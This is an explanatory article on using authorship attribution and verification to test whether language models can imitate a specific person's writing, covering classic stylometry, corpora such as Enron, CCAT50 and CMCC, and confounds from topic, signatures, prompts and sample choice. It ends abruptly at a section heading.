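# Authorship attribution as a test of whether a language model writes like a particular person

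## From identifying authors to testing imitation

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which of several candidate authors wrote a text. Since the nineteenth century, scholars have tried to do this by counting features of the text, mostly to settle literary and historical puzzles. Since 2024, researchers have also used it to test whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write like a particular person. If the imitation is good, an attribution method should attribute the model's text to that person.

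A dispute over the *Federalist Papers*, political essays by John Jay, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, shaped the field. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written twelve of the essays. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the candidates used a small set of common words, such as "and" and "to", and found that these frequencies distinguished the candidates well (Stamatatos, *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, 2008).

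Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a body of writing, have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, give an example from Reddit. One comment reads "don't suggest an open relationship if you're not ready", and another begins "it's clear that these are wildly different situations". The same person wrote both comments, which are on different subjects but both start in lower case. Someone else wrote a third comment, which is about open relationships like the first.

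Most attribution studies use a closed set, in which the scorer must choose one of the listed authors. In an open set, the true author may not be on the list. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, 2,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never made the reviews or their authorship public. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews without a list of candidates, and for 76% when told to pick from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. About 16% of the reviews were by people who had kept their names off that list, so every permitted answer for those reviews was wrong. In a closed-set test of imitation, this is true of every text, because a language model wrote it and the list contains only people.

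### Cues, style and topic

By one estimate that Stamatatos cites, researchers had proposed nearly 1,000 measures of writing style by the late 1990s. The oldest are the lengths of words and sentences. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, are among the best measures because writers use them largely without thinking and need them whatever the subject. Counting a few hundred different words is enough to tell authors apart, while sorting texts by theme takes several thousand. Punctuation also helps, as do character n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive characters. N-grams capture word endings, punctuation and capitals, and misspellings affect them less than they affect word counts. For example, "simplistic" and "simpilstc" are counted as different words but share many three-character runs. In emails, greetings and signatures are further clues.

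John Burrows's "Delta" method of 2002 shows how counts become a decision. It originally took the 150 most frequent words and expressed the rate of each one as a z-score, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then compared the unknown text with each candidate's known writing:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(word in unknown text) − z(word in candidate's texts)|

Here n is the number of words, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the predicted author. If the unknown text uses "of" at 1.2 standard deviations above average, a candidate at 1.0 is 0.2 away on that word and a candidate at −0.5 is 1.7 away. Stamatatos reports that the method works very well on texts of at least 1,500 words and less well on shorter ones, though the right author is still usually among the five nearest candidates.

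Newer methods leave the choice of cues to a neural network. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model from scratch on each author's works, and found that each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by others. They used this to confirm that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. The drawback is that it can be hard to tell which cues the network uses.

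That matters because a text carries evidence about its author in both how it is written (style) and what it is about (topic). A classifier is trained only to name the right author, so it will use whichever helps. Stamatatos imagines two authors, one with articles about politics and the other with articles about sport. The words that best separate them will be about politics and sport. Restricting the classifier to function words reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers have found that these words also carry some information about topic. People also change their style with their topic. Wegmann and colleagues point out that someone may write formally about a career and casually about a hobby.

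Topic is a good clue to who wrote an anonymous text, and language models appear to use it too. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates and cited "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter" in its explanation. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its answer, but this one is consistent with the model having used both syntax and topic. But topic can mislead in a test of imitation. The person running the test usually tells the model what to write about, so a match of topic doesn't show that the model can write like the author.

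### Turning attribution into a test

Authorship attribution normally identifies who wrote a text. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used it to test imitation instead. The researchers adjusted a language model to fit one person's writing, and reasoned that an attribution method should then be more likely to attribute the model's new text to that person. This allowed old attribution datasets to be used as tests of alignment, which here means fitting a model's output to what one individual would want.

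*Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (2022) used an early form of this test. Researchers rewrote posts by one little-known author in the style of another, then gave the results to an identification model that ranked 111,396 possible authors. On a version of the data that helped to control for content, the intended author ranked in the top eight 12–13% of the time. That is a low success rate for impersonation, but a random ranking would place the intended author in the top eight less than 0.01% of the time.

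Interest in single authors came from a complaint about how developers train language models. The usual method collects many people's judgements about which of two answers is better and uses them to fit a reward function, which gives each answer a score. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume that a single reward function underlies all the judgements and treat disagreement as noise. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example. If 60% of the judges prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training will favour directness, and the model will suit the minority badly. It will suit a person even less if they are in the minority on formality, length and tone at once.

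Collecting the same kind of data from one person is not a realistic remedy, because the training takes at least thousands of comparisons, which Shaikh and colleagues consider infeasible for a single user. Most people can instead supply a few things they have already written. The researchers used seven training texts per author because some authors in their data had only about a dozen texts in all.

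With so few texts, the tester also has no personal reward function to measure against. Attribution can fill that gap because the author's old writing already carries the author's name, so nobody has to ask the author for anything more. Other tests of personalised models measure accuracy at a task or agreement with a user's preferences. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, argues that fidelity to an author's style is a different quantity from either. That seems right, since a model could predict the rating a customer would give a product and still sound nothing like the customer.

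To evaluate their training method, DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4, rather than an attribution model, which of two texts was closer to the author's own writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) did use attribution models, along with verification models, and trained both on human writing. They call attribution and verification "promising proxies" for judging imitation, a description the reasoning can support.

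### What a high score supports

The reasoning is a chain: the model matches the author's habits, so the scorer names the author, so a high score is evidence of a match. The last step runs backwards, from an effect to one of its possible causes. How much it proves depends on a ratio:

P(scorer names the author | match) ÷ P(scorer names the author | no match)

If the scorer would often name the author anyway, the ratio is close to one and a high score means little.

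The chain breaks if the scorer responds to something other than style. Topic can raise a score with no imitation at all: on news articles, the attribution models of Wang and colleagues placed the intended author in their top five for 88% of the texts that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote without seeing any of that author's work, against 92% when it had seen five samples. An error in the opposite direction is possible too, because language models have recognisable habits of their own. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, used LUAR, a neural network that turns texts into vectors so that those by one author lie close together, to compare imitations of 50 bloggers with the bloggers' real posts. The best method reached an average similarity of 0.51. Posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.63. By this measure the imitations resembled their targets less than an unrelated human did, although LUAR could still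 tell imitations of different bloggers apart. The prompting may therefore have moved the style in the right direction, with the model's own habits hiding the movement from anyone who looked only at the main score. (The prompts also carried each blogger's topics, which could explain some of the separation.)

The model that scores an imitation may also share the errors of the model that wrote it. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then had the same model guess who wrote them. Among the 166 users whom the model both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named the target from at least one imitation for 74. It named none of the 149 users who met neither condition. This is good evidence that the model stores something specific about the people it recognises, but weaker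 evidence that the imitations were faithful, since a caricature could pass if it guided both the writing and the guessing. The model also chose the topic of each comment, and the researchers note that no human reader judged the results.

The inference also fails if style includes things that the scorer ignores. In an example from Stamatatos, a method that counts single words records "take on", "the second take" and "take a bath" as three uses of "take". Such a method also has no information about how the writer builds a paragraph or an argument. Richer scorers measure more, but any classifier built only to separate a fixed list of people relies on the habits that distinguish the author from the others on the list. Habits that everyone on the list shares don't help it, even though a reader would notice if they were missing. A model's text could therefore be attributed to the author if it reproduced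 two or three conspicuous tics and got the rest of the style wrong.

### The steps of a test

The study by Wang and colleagues contains all the steps of a full test.

1. Collect texts by known authors. Wang and colleagues took emails, blog posts, news articles and forum posts by 400 people.
2. Split each author's texts into two parts. The training part supplies writing samples for the imitating model and teaches the attribution model who writes how. The test part stays out of both.
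3. Write a prompt for each test text. The researchers had a language model produce a content summary, a neutral description of what the text says, so that the imitating model would have to supply the style itself.
4. Generate the imitations. In the few-shot condition the model received the summary and five of the author's texts, picked at random. In the zero-shot condition it received only the summary, which gives a baseline for a model that has no samples to imitate.
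5. Score them. The attribution model names the likeliest authors of each new text, and the verification model judges whether the new text and the original have the same author. Wang and colleagues report top-5 accuracy for attribution: the share of texts for which the right author is among the scorer's five best guesses.
6. Put human text through the same scorer. The true author was in the top five for 79.8% of the real emails and 95.5% of the real blog posts. Few-shot imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 59.6% on emails and 44.3% on blog posts, so they fell about 20 points short of the real author on emails and 51 points short on blogs.

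## Choosing the texts: emails, blog posts and news articles

The first step, collecting texts by known authors, largely determines which clues a scorer can use. Some have little to do with style. For example, one person may be the only author who writes about airlines, and another may type their name at the end of every email. Researchers who test imitation have mostly reused English-language corpora (collections of texts for research) that others built for other purposes, so their tests contain the same clues as those corpora.

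The table compares five of them. For Enron, the blogs and Reddit, the figures describe the selections that Wang and colleagues used, which are much smaller than the originals.

| Corpus | Authors | Texts per author | Average length (words) | Written | Link between topic and author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMCC | 21 students | 36 | 601 | by 2008 | None by design: everyone covers the same six topics |
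| CCAT50, or Reuters C50 | 50 journalists | 100 | 502 or 584, by different counts | August 1996 to August 1997 | Strong: each journalist covers a beat |
| Enron email | 150 employees | about 52 | 309 | by 2004 | Moderate: people write about their own jobs |
| Blog Authorship Corpus | 100 bloggers | about 504 | 319 | by August 2004 | Weak, though people return to the same parts of their lives |
| Reddit | 100 users | about 169 | 333 | by 2017 | Moderate: people return to the same forums |

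### The same topics for every author

CMCC, the Computer Mediated Communication Corpus, is the closest of the five to a controlled experiment. Goldstein-Stewart, Goodwin and colleagues recruited equal numbers of male and female college students and collected each student's opinions on six current topics in six genres: email, blog, chat, essay, interview and group discussion (*Creating and Using a Correlated Corpus to Glean Communicative Commonalities*, 2008). They randomised the order of both genres and topics. *Developing a Benchmark for Reducing Data Bias in Authorship Attribution* (Murauer and Specht, 2021) lists the topics as the church, gay marriage, privacy rights, the legalisation of marijuana, the war in Iraq and gender discrimination. A complete set is 36 texts per person. *New: The Computer Mediated Communication Corpus* (Sabin, 2009) announced complete sets for 21 people, among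 more than 900 samples in all.

The corpus was originally meant for finding features that go with the choice of genre, not for attribution (Sabin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2008, *Gender Differences across Correlated Corpora*). Its makers soon used it to identify people (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, 2009, *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*).

CMCC is useful because several students answered the same question, such as whether the Catholic Church needs to adapt to the twenty-first century. A tester can therefore compare two people's answers to one question, and a scorer can't use subject matter to tell them apart. Shaikh and colleagues checked their language-model judge this way, but they could do so only on CMCC because no two authors in their news data wrote to the same prompt.

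Even when all the authors write about the same topics, the content of a text can still hint at who wrote it. Shaikh and colleagues kept only the emails and blog posts, which leaves each student with one of each on six topics. Seven of these 12 texts are used for training. If the split was random, a test text had a 7 in 11 chance that the same student's other text on that topic was in the training set. A model asked for a student's email about marijuana may therefore have seen the student's blog post about marijuana, and could repeat its opinions and arguments. A judge might then mistake the repetition for a match of style. Murauer and Specht avoid this by training on five topics and testing on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. They do the same with genres.

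CMCC's main weakness is that it is small and somewhat artificial. It covers 21 people from one college population, who wrote or spoke about public controversies at researchers' request. Everyday emails are rarely about topics like privacy rights, so a good result on CMCC is only modest evidence that a model could draft someone's ordinary correspondence.

### What CCAT is, and why beats matter

The articles in CCAT are Reuters news stories, as other researchers say, although Shaikh and colleagues describe theirs as the work of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's French service. They come from Reuters Corpus Volume 1, an archive that Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) documented in *RCV1* with the help of Reuters staff. The archive was meant to contain all and only the English-language stories that Reuters journalists produced between 20 August 1996 and 19 August 1997. CCAT is the code that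 Reuters gave to corporate and industrial stories. The other three top-level codes covered economics, markets, and government and social affairs.

One story with the CCAT code reports that shares in Tylan General, an equipment maker, jumped after the company said it might sell itself. CCAT is the most common code in the archive, appearing on 381,327 of 804,414 stories, according to *RCV1 dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The mistake in Shaikh and colleagues' appendix doesn't affect their results, since they name the Reuters archive as their source in the same sentence.

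CCAT50, also called Reuters C50, is a subset of this archive containing articles by 50 journalists. Each journalist has 50 texts for training and 50 for testing, so no author is easier to identify just because the classifier was trained on more of their work. The articles also share a publisher, year and broad subject.

Each journalist in the corpus writes within a fixed beat, so the narrower subject differs from one journalist to another. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) includes the corpus for this reason, as a control in which topic can stand in for identity, and its tests confirm that it can. In a test of imitation, the prompt supplies the beat, so a model's text could be attributed to the right journalist because of its topic rather than its style. News agencies also edit their copy to a common standard, which probably leaves less personal style to imitate.

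Duplicates are a smaller problem. Lewis and colleagues found 2,500 to 30,000 duplicate documents in the full archive, depending on how strictly they defined a duplicate. Some were routine financial reports with very similar wording, and others were successive drafts of one story. If one draft falls in the training half and another in the test half, a classifier can recognise the story without learning anything about the journalist. A tester can search for near-identical pairs before relying on the split.

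### Emails and their signatures

The Enron corpus contains about 500,000 emails by employees of the Enron Corporation, an American energy company. It is useful because these are real messages that people sent at work, and drafting email is one of the most likely uses of a personalised model. But the corpus wasn't designed to control for topic, and employees had different jobs and wrote about different things. Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CROSSNEWS* that topic, combined with counts of short word and character sequences, reliably approximates authorship on Enron.

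Emails also contain names. Malik and Awan measured how much this affects attribution among 20 Enron users, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. They tested two attribution methods, LUAR and a stylometric classifier that counts short sequences of characters and words. They then repeated the test after removing sign-off names and quoted text from the emails.

| Attribution method | Accuracy on original emails | Accuracy after stripping |
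|---|---|---|
| Stylometric classifier | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| LUAR | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Both methods still did far better than chance without the names and quoted text in the emails, so most of the signal came from something else. Removing the same material from blogs made no difference, which suggests that these clues to the author are particular to email. Malik and Awan removed names and quoted text together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop. Quoted text is also a separate problem, since it is often somebody else's writing.

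Signatures in emails can inflate scores on a test of imitation. A language model that sees five emails ending in the same name can copy the name, and an attribution model that learned to rely on it will then pick the right author. Some of what the language model appears to learn from the samples could therefore be just the author's name.

Common ways of cleaning the corpus don't prevent this. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) removed information about senders and receivers and discarded short emails. Wang and colleagues kept only internal emails between two people, and excluded automated messages, forwarded messages, bulk messages and anything with an attachment. These steps are sensible, but they may not remove a name that the sender typed at the bottom. How much to remove is partly a matter of judgement. The name after "Cheers" isn't part of a person's style, but ending every email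 with "Cheers" is a habit that a good imitation should reproduce.

### Blogs and forum posts

The Blog Authorship Corpus contains posts that researchers gathered from 19,320 bloggers on Blogger.com in August 2004. Most of it is informal writing about daily life. Malik and Awan chose it because topic is only weakly associated with the author. This makes it a better test of style than news.

The content of a blog post can still help identify its author, if only weakly. Someone who blogs for years will mention the same friends, pets and employers, and a content summary may pass these details to the imitating model. The zero-shot results of Wang and colleagues give some sign of this. The right blogger was in the top five for 16% to 20% of the texts, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

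Wang and colleagues took the 100 bloggers with the most posts of between 100 and 1,500 words. They split each person's posts evenly between training and testing, aiming for similar distributions of length, topic, age and gender in the two halves. The average blogger they selected has about 504 posts, far more than most people publish. Choosing authors this way could make attribution look easier than it is. Malik and Awan, who also selected authors with many documents, checked for this by drawing bloggers at random. Accuracy on the random draws ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, close to the roughly 0.81 in their main experiment. This suggests that the selection didn't inflate the scorer's accuracy much, but it doesn't show that prolific bloggers are as easy to imitate as other people.

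The Reddit set that Wang and colleagues introduced to this kind of test comes from a 2017 collection for training systems to summarise text. They again took the 100 most active authors. People write differently in different subreddits, the topic-based forums that make up the site, so they gave each author roughly the same mix of subreddits in the training and test halves. Otherwise, a scorer could fail just because it was trained on someone's posts in a cooking forum and tested on their posts in a legal one.

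However, balancing the halves this way lets the scorer keep using topic as a clue. If an author posts mostly about cooking, both halves will contain cooking. A tester who wanted to isolate style would test each author on subreddits missing from the training half. Both designs are reasonable, but only the second tests whether the scorer can recognise a person outside their usual subreddits.

Studies that use the same corpus can set different tests. Wen and colleagues' version of Enron has 174 authors and emails averaging 197 words, while Wang and colleagues' version has 150 authors and emails averaging 309 words. For blogs, the averages are 116 and 319 words. Much of the difference in length probably comes from Wang and colleagues' minimum of 100 words. Short texts contain fewer clues, so two tests on Enron may differ considerably in difficulty.

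### Two genres from each author

People often want help with a kind of writing they have few samples of. For example, someone might supply old emails and ask for a blog post. Wang and colleagues tested imitation only within a genre, citing a lack of corpora in which the same person writes in several genres. One such corpus, CMCC, has existed since 2008, but it is very small. CrossNews, published by Ma and colleagues in 2025, is much larger.

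CrossNews pairs journalists' news articles with their posts on Twitter, now X. Its most reliable part, the "gold" set, covers 500 journalists from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*, with 100 articles and 100 tweets from each. The researchers identified the Twitter accounts by hand and removed bylines and location tags from the articles. A second, "silver" set covers 2,260 journalists whose accounts the researchers matched automatically. The researchers estimate that 93.6% of these matches are right, based on a sample of 300 that human annotators checked. Where a match is wrong, a tester would be treating two people's writing as one author's.

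Ma and colleagues then tried to identify all 500 gold-set journalists, using 30 known texts for each. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. A classifier that counts short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech got these results:

| Known texts | Texts to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Articles | 61.4% |
| Tweets | Tweets | 24.4% |
| Articles | Tweets | 8.1% |
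| Tweets | Articles | 3.5% |

No method in the study exceeded 22% across genres, probably because many useful clues are specific to one genre. In a related experiment on verification, the strongest features for articles included the word "said", and those for tweets included hashtags and exclamation marks. Nearly every method still beat chance across genres, so writers seem to keep some habits when they switch genre.

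These results make it hard to test imitation across genres. If a scorer trained on articles recognises only 8% of journalists' real tweets, a low score for an imitation tweet is almost no evidence that the imitation is poor. With a corpus like CrossNews, the tester can avoid this problem by showing the imitating model only the articles and training the scorer on the real tweets. The scorer then compares tweets with tweets, while the model still has to imitate across genres.

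Topic and author are still linked in CrossNews. Ma and colleagues found that 97.6% of the gold-set journalists write their articles mainly on one topic, though the topic categories are broad and politics alone accounts for 60.7% of articles.

### How many authors to include

The number of authors in a test determines its chance level. With N authors in a closed set, a random ranking puts the right one in the top k with probability k/N. For top-5 accuracy, this is 3.3% on the 150 Enron authors, 5% on the 100 bloggers or Reddit users, and 10% on the 50 journalists of CCAT50. A top-5 score of 40% would be 12 times chance on Enron but four times chance on CCAT50.

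Adding authors also usually makes the task harder, because more people might write like the target. For example, Ma and colleagues note that earlier work had reported competitive results from asking a language model to attribute texts, but with at most 20 candidates. When they applied the same approach to 500 candidates, it barely beat random guessing.

Dividing by the chance rate doesn't make results on different corpora comparable, though, since difficulty also depends on who the authors are. Fifty journalists on 50 beats may be easier to separate than 21 students arguing about the same six topics. Murauer and Specht compared CCAT50 with film reviews by 62 people, a similar number of authors with texts of broadly similar length. The accuracy of their neural models still differed greatly between the two, especially with only a few training texts per author. Luyckx and Daelemans (2011), in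 *The Effect of Author Set Size and Data Size in Authorship Attribution*, argue that nobody can claim one method is superior without addressing such choices, including how evenly the training texts are spread over the authors.

The second effect is on how far a result generalises. Each target author is one test case, and some people are much easier to imitate than others. Shaikh and colleagues scored their imitations through paired comparisons, for which chance is 50% however many authors there are. But they used only ten authors from each corpus, with two or three test texts per author. Generating more imitations of the same people would make their average score more precise, but would add little evidence about anyone else.

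A tester may want to choose the number of candidates separately from the number to imitate. For example, the tester could train the scorer on 100 candidates, which keeps chance accuracy low, and generate imitations of only 30 of them if generation is expensive.

### Whether the model has already read the texts

All five corpora in the table predate ChatGPT, so a tester can be fairly confident that people wrote the texts without help from a language model. But researchers have been sharing the corpora for years, and developers train language models on very large amounts of public text. The training data of a model under test may therefore include emails or articles that should be new to it.

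This could inflate a score in several ways. A content summary might prompt the model to reproduce parts of the original. The model might also have learned an author's style from texts outside the samples. A high few-shot score would then overstate what it can learn from five texts by an unfamiliar author. Desai and colleagues' experiment suggests this can happen, since Claude Opus 5.5 produced recognisable imitations of some Reddit users from little more than a username. A language-model judge could have the same problem if it has memorised the original text.

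Language models have probably seen some corpora more than others in training. Murauer and Specht found in 2021 that anyone could download CCAT50, while CMCC required permission from its makers. That restriction makes CMCC less likely to be in a model's training data, but it's weak evidence of this because copies can still circulate.

Wang and colleagues' data allow a partial check on copying. They measured the overlap between generated and original texts with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The averages were 0.19 to 0.21 without samples and 0.23 to 0.26 with five. Wholesale copying would give much higher scores, so it can't have been common. A few texts could still have been memorised without raising the average much, and low overlap doesn't rule out that the model already knew the author's habits.

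Comparing against the zero-shot baseline will also cancel part of the effect of recall, since a model that recalls a text from the summary alone should get a higher zero-shot score too. It won't cancel all of it, because writing samples may help the model identify the author.

A more direct solution is to use texts that the model can't have seen. For identification, Desai and colleagues used peer reviews that a conference had never published. For imitation, Shaikh and colleagues ran a separate study in which 16 participants produced new emails. But the participants received drafts from GPT-4, which they could edit or ignore, and Shaikh and colleagues report that people often changed only about half of a draft. Some of the "human" style in those emails therefore came from a language model. Private writing from before late 2022, such as old emails that volunteers never posted anywhere, would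 largely avoid both overlap with the training data and AI-written text, though it would take more effort to collect and require the volunteers' consent.

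## Writing the prompts, and why results do not carry over between them

An attribution corpus contains texts and their authors' names but rarely prompts, because most of the authors weren't answering a request. To get comparable texts from a language model, a tester must write a prompt for each original text, and how they do this can change the test's result.

CMCC is an exception because the students answered set questions, which a tester can reuse. For other corpora there are three main options. The table shows what each might look like for an invented email that reads "hey joanne, any chance we can push weds to 3?? totally swamped. cheers, K".

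| Type of prompt | Example | What it gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Write an email based on this: "hey joanne, any chance we can push weds to 3??" | The author's own words, lower case and punctuation |
| Content summary | The writer asks Joanne to move Wednesday's meeting to three o'clock because they are busy. | The facts, and often their order |
| Task description | Write an email to Joanne to reschedule Wednesday's meeting. | The purpose and a few facts |

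### First sentences

First sentences are easy to extract as prompts, but they contain the style that the model is supposed to supply. Sawant measured this effect in PersonalBench by having the language model Qwen 3 32B write blog posts from a prompt, with no other information about the blogger. A second model, GLM-4 32B, then judged whether the same person could have written both the output and a real post by the blogger. It answered yes for 50% of the outputs when the prompts were first sentences, and for 22% when they were neutral summaries.

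The same judge answered yes for only 30% of the bloggers' own posts, so with first-sentence prompts, the outputs of a model given no other information about the author scored higher than the author's own writing. One reason may be that the outputs repeated the first sentence from the prompt. The paper's examples show each output beside the post its summary came from, and if the judge saw the same pairs, that sentence would appear in both texts.

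The choice of prompt also reversed a comparison between methods. The judge checked each output for five of the author's style traits. Showing the model five of the author's posts lowered the share of traits present by 0.080 with first-sentence prompts but raised it by 0.049 with summaries. A tester who used only first sentences would have concluded that writing samples make imitation worse. This reversal is less certain than the fall from 50% to 22%, because the margins of error on the trait scores are about 0.06 and the judge listed quite different traits when asked again about the same author.

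Giving the model an author's opening words doesn't always raise the score. Wang and colleagues gave the model five samples plus the start of the real text (50 words or a fifth of it, whichever was shorter) and scored only the continuation. Top-5 accuracy fell on three of the four corpora, including from 69% to 61% on Enron, perhaps because the scored part of an email no longer included the greeting. The author's words are probably most misleading when they can reappear in the scored text.

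### Content summaries

A summary can still reveal how the author writes. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a summary that was "brief yet comprehensive" and captured the key points. They didn't tell it to avoid the author's wording, so a distinctive phrase could have ended up in the prompt. Their prompts also stated the genre and an approximate word count. If that count came from the original text, it revealed the text's length, which is partly a matter of the author's habit. The word count can't explain why few-shot imitations scored higher than zero-shot ones, because both kinds of prompt included it, but it could have raised both scores.

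Sawant asked for much less, only one or two plain sentences that stated the topic without copying the author's words. This creates the opposite problem, because the summary can leave out details needed to imitate the post. One blogger had marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier, which the summary described as "a retrospective look at entries from one year ago". The imitations were general reflections on the past year, with no list. Another blogger had quoted a poem by John Henry Newman. The summary mentioned a poem about reverence and redemption but didn't name it, so no model could have identified the poem from the summary. One imitation referred to an anonymous poem in an old prayer book instead.

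In both cases the summary removed something that a reader of the blog would recognise. It's debatable whether quoting a poem in full is style or content, but a model can't reproduce the habit if the prompt omits the material. Sawant's prompts also always asked for two or three paragraphs, which would penalise imitations of anyone who writes one-line posts.

Probably no summary is perfectly neutral, but a tester can measure how much the prompts reveal about the author by scoring the zero-shot outputs. If a new way of writing summaries raises that score, the new summaries reveal more about the author.

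### Task descriptions

Task descriptions are closer to what people type when they want help. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) used them to build an email assistant that runs on the user's own computer. They had a language model turn each of a person's old emails into an instruction with "just enough information for an assistant to write the original email", such as a request to write to Joanne and set up a meeting on Wednesday. This technique is called reverse instructions because it works backwards from an answer to a request. The researchers trained the assistant on these pairs of instructions and emails, and tested it on instructions made the same way from emails it hadn't seen.

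A short instruction leaves the model to make up more of the content, so the output is unlikely to be close to the real email, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out. This is a problem for scores that count shared words and for verification models that compare an imitation with the original. An attribution model is less affected because it predicts whose writing the text resembles overall.

The content of a task description can also identify the author. If only one person in the corpus writes to Joanne, her name identifies that person. Nicolicioiu and colleagues changed the names of Enron and its executives so that the company's name wouldn't influence the model. Replacing recipients' names as well would keep them from identifying the author.

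The most reliable way to keep a person's wording out of a prompt is to write the prompt before the person writes the text. In their user study, Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to choose email-writing tasks and then write the emails, so the prompts couldn't contain wording taken from the emails. The drawback is that the tester has to recruit people instead of reusing a corpus.

### Which samples to show

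The choice of writing samples for a few-shot prompt can matter as much as the wording of the task. In a follow-up to their main test, Wang and colleagues used software that sorts texts into topics to replace the five random samples with five on the same topic as the test text. They expected this to help.

| Corpus | Top-5 accuracy, random samples | Top-5 accuracy, samples on the same topic | Top-5 accuracy, no samples |
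|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 69% | 36% | 27–29% |
| CCAT50 | 90% | 81% | 84–88% |
| Reddit | 35% | 17% | 19% |
| Blogs | 44% | 22% | 16–20% |

The last column is only roughly comparable with the others. It comes from the full test sets and four language models, while the follow-up used ten test texts for each of 30 or 50 authors and a partly different set of three models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of the author's stylistic range, which makes the author's habits harder to pick up. This could explain why such samples help less than randomly chosen ones, but not why they were barely better than no samples on Enron and blogs, and apparently worse on CCAT50 and Reddit. Five similar texts by the right person should still be more useful than none.

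Two of their other results also count against the explanation. When they varied the number of random samples from two to ten, attribution and verification accuracy changed very little. Ten samples should show much more of someone's range than two, so accuracy should have risen if range was what mattered. They also measured style separately, using counts of linguistic features. Switching to samples on the same topic hardly changed this measure, which went from 72% to 70% for Enron and stayed at 83% for the blogs. If the model had learned less about the author's style, this measure should have fallen too.

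Alternatively, the attribution model may have been responding to topic. Random samples cover more of the author's usual subjects, so the imitating model may borrow words from them that help to identify the author. Samples on one topic supply fewer such words. This would explain why attribution fell while the feature-based measure didn't. However, emails on one topic still contain the author's name and sign-off, so it's surprising that accuracy on Enron fell so much. The cause is unclear, and someone should replicate the result before relying on it. Masking names and topical words in the imitations would be a useful way to test whether the gap remains.

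In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six language models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Across the models, imitation was most successful when the author's samples were consistent with each other. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that range helps, because Gupta and Ishihara compared different authors, while Wang and colleagues compared different samples from the same author. Gupta and Ishihara also measured success by how close an imitation was to the samples, and it is easier to get close to samples that are similar to each other.

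More samples may help a method that trains the model instead of just prompting it. DITTO, the training method of Shaikh and colleagues, improved by about 12% when they increased the number of training texts from one to three, and by only about 15% in total when they used seven.

Because the choice of samples can have such a large effect, a tester should give every model and method the same ones. Otherwise a difference in results between two methods could come from the samples.

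### Carrying a style to a new task

A good result on one set of prompts is most useful if it predicts results on others. This depends on whether the model can keep the author's style on a new task, whether the scorer can still recognise the author there, and whether the ranking of methods stays the same. Any of these can fail without the others failing.

Shaikh and colleagues list pairs of training and test prompts that show what they expected of the model. In one pair from the user study, the training prompt is about a recent film or TV show and the test prompt is about a new recipe. In a pair from CMCC, the student gives an opinion on Denver's marijuana law in training, and the model has to answer whether the Catholic Church should adapt to the twenty-first century. Both pairs change the subject. The CMCC pair still calls for an opinion on a public controversy, but the user-study pair also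 changes the task, from discussing a plot to recommending a dish.

One participant's email about the film *Tenet*, included in the paper, uses "OMG", "lol" and "N-E-WAYZ" and has no greeting. When asked for the recipe email, the model trained on this person's writing produced a casual email with loose sentences and a double exclamation mark. But the published excerpt has none of that slang and opens with "Hey friend! Hope you're doing well." The model seems to have reproduced the informality better than the specific habits. This is only one example, and the participant's other emails may have had greetings.

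Using "N-E-WAYZ" again would probably have helped a scorer pick the right person, but people don't use their favourite expressions in every email, so the model may have been right to leave it out. A tester would need several real emails from the participant to know how often the word should appear.

The user study also kept the tasks fairly similar. GPT-4 was instructed to suggest tasks that would "result in writing with the same style or values", such as all casual or all formal. Participants could write their own tasks instead, but the study is still better evidence that a style can carry over to a new subject than that a model can adjust when someone needs to be more formal.

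Testing on unfamiliar tasks also makes copying less useful, since few sentences from a film discussion would fit in a recipe. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the best imitator, but it had reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Copied phrases bring an imitation closer to the samples without showing that the model can write anything new in that style.

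### Whether the scorer recognises the author

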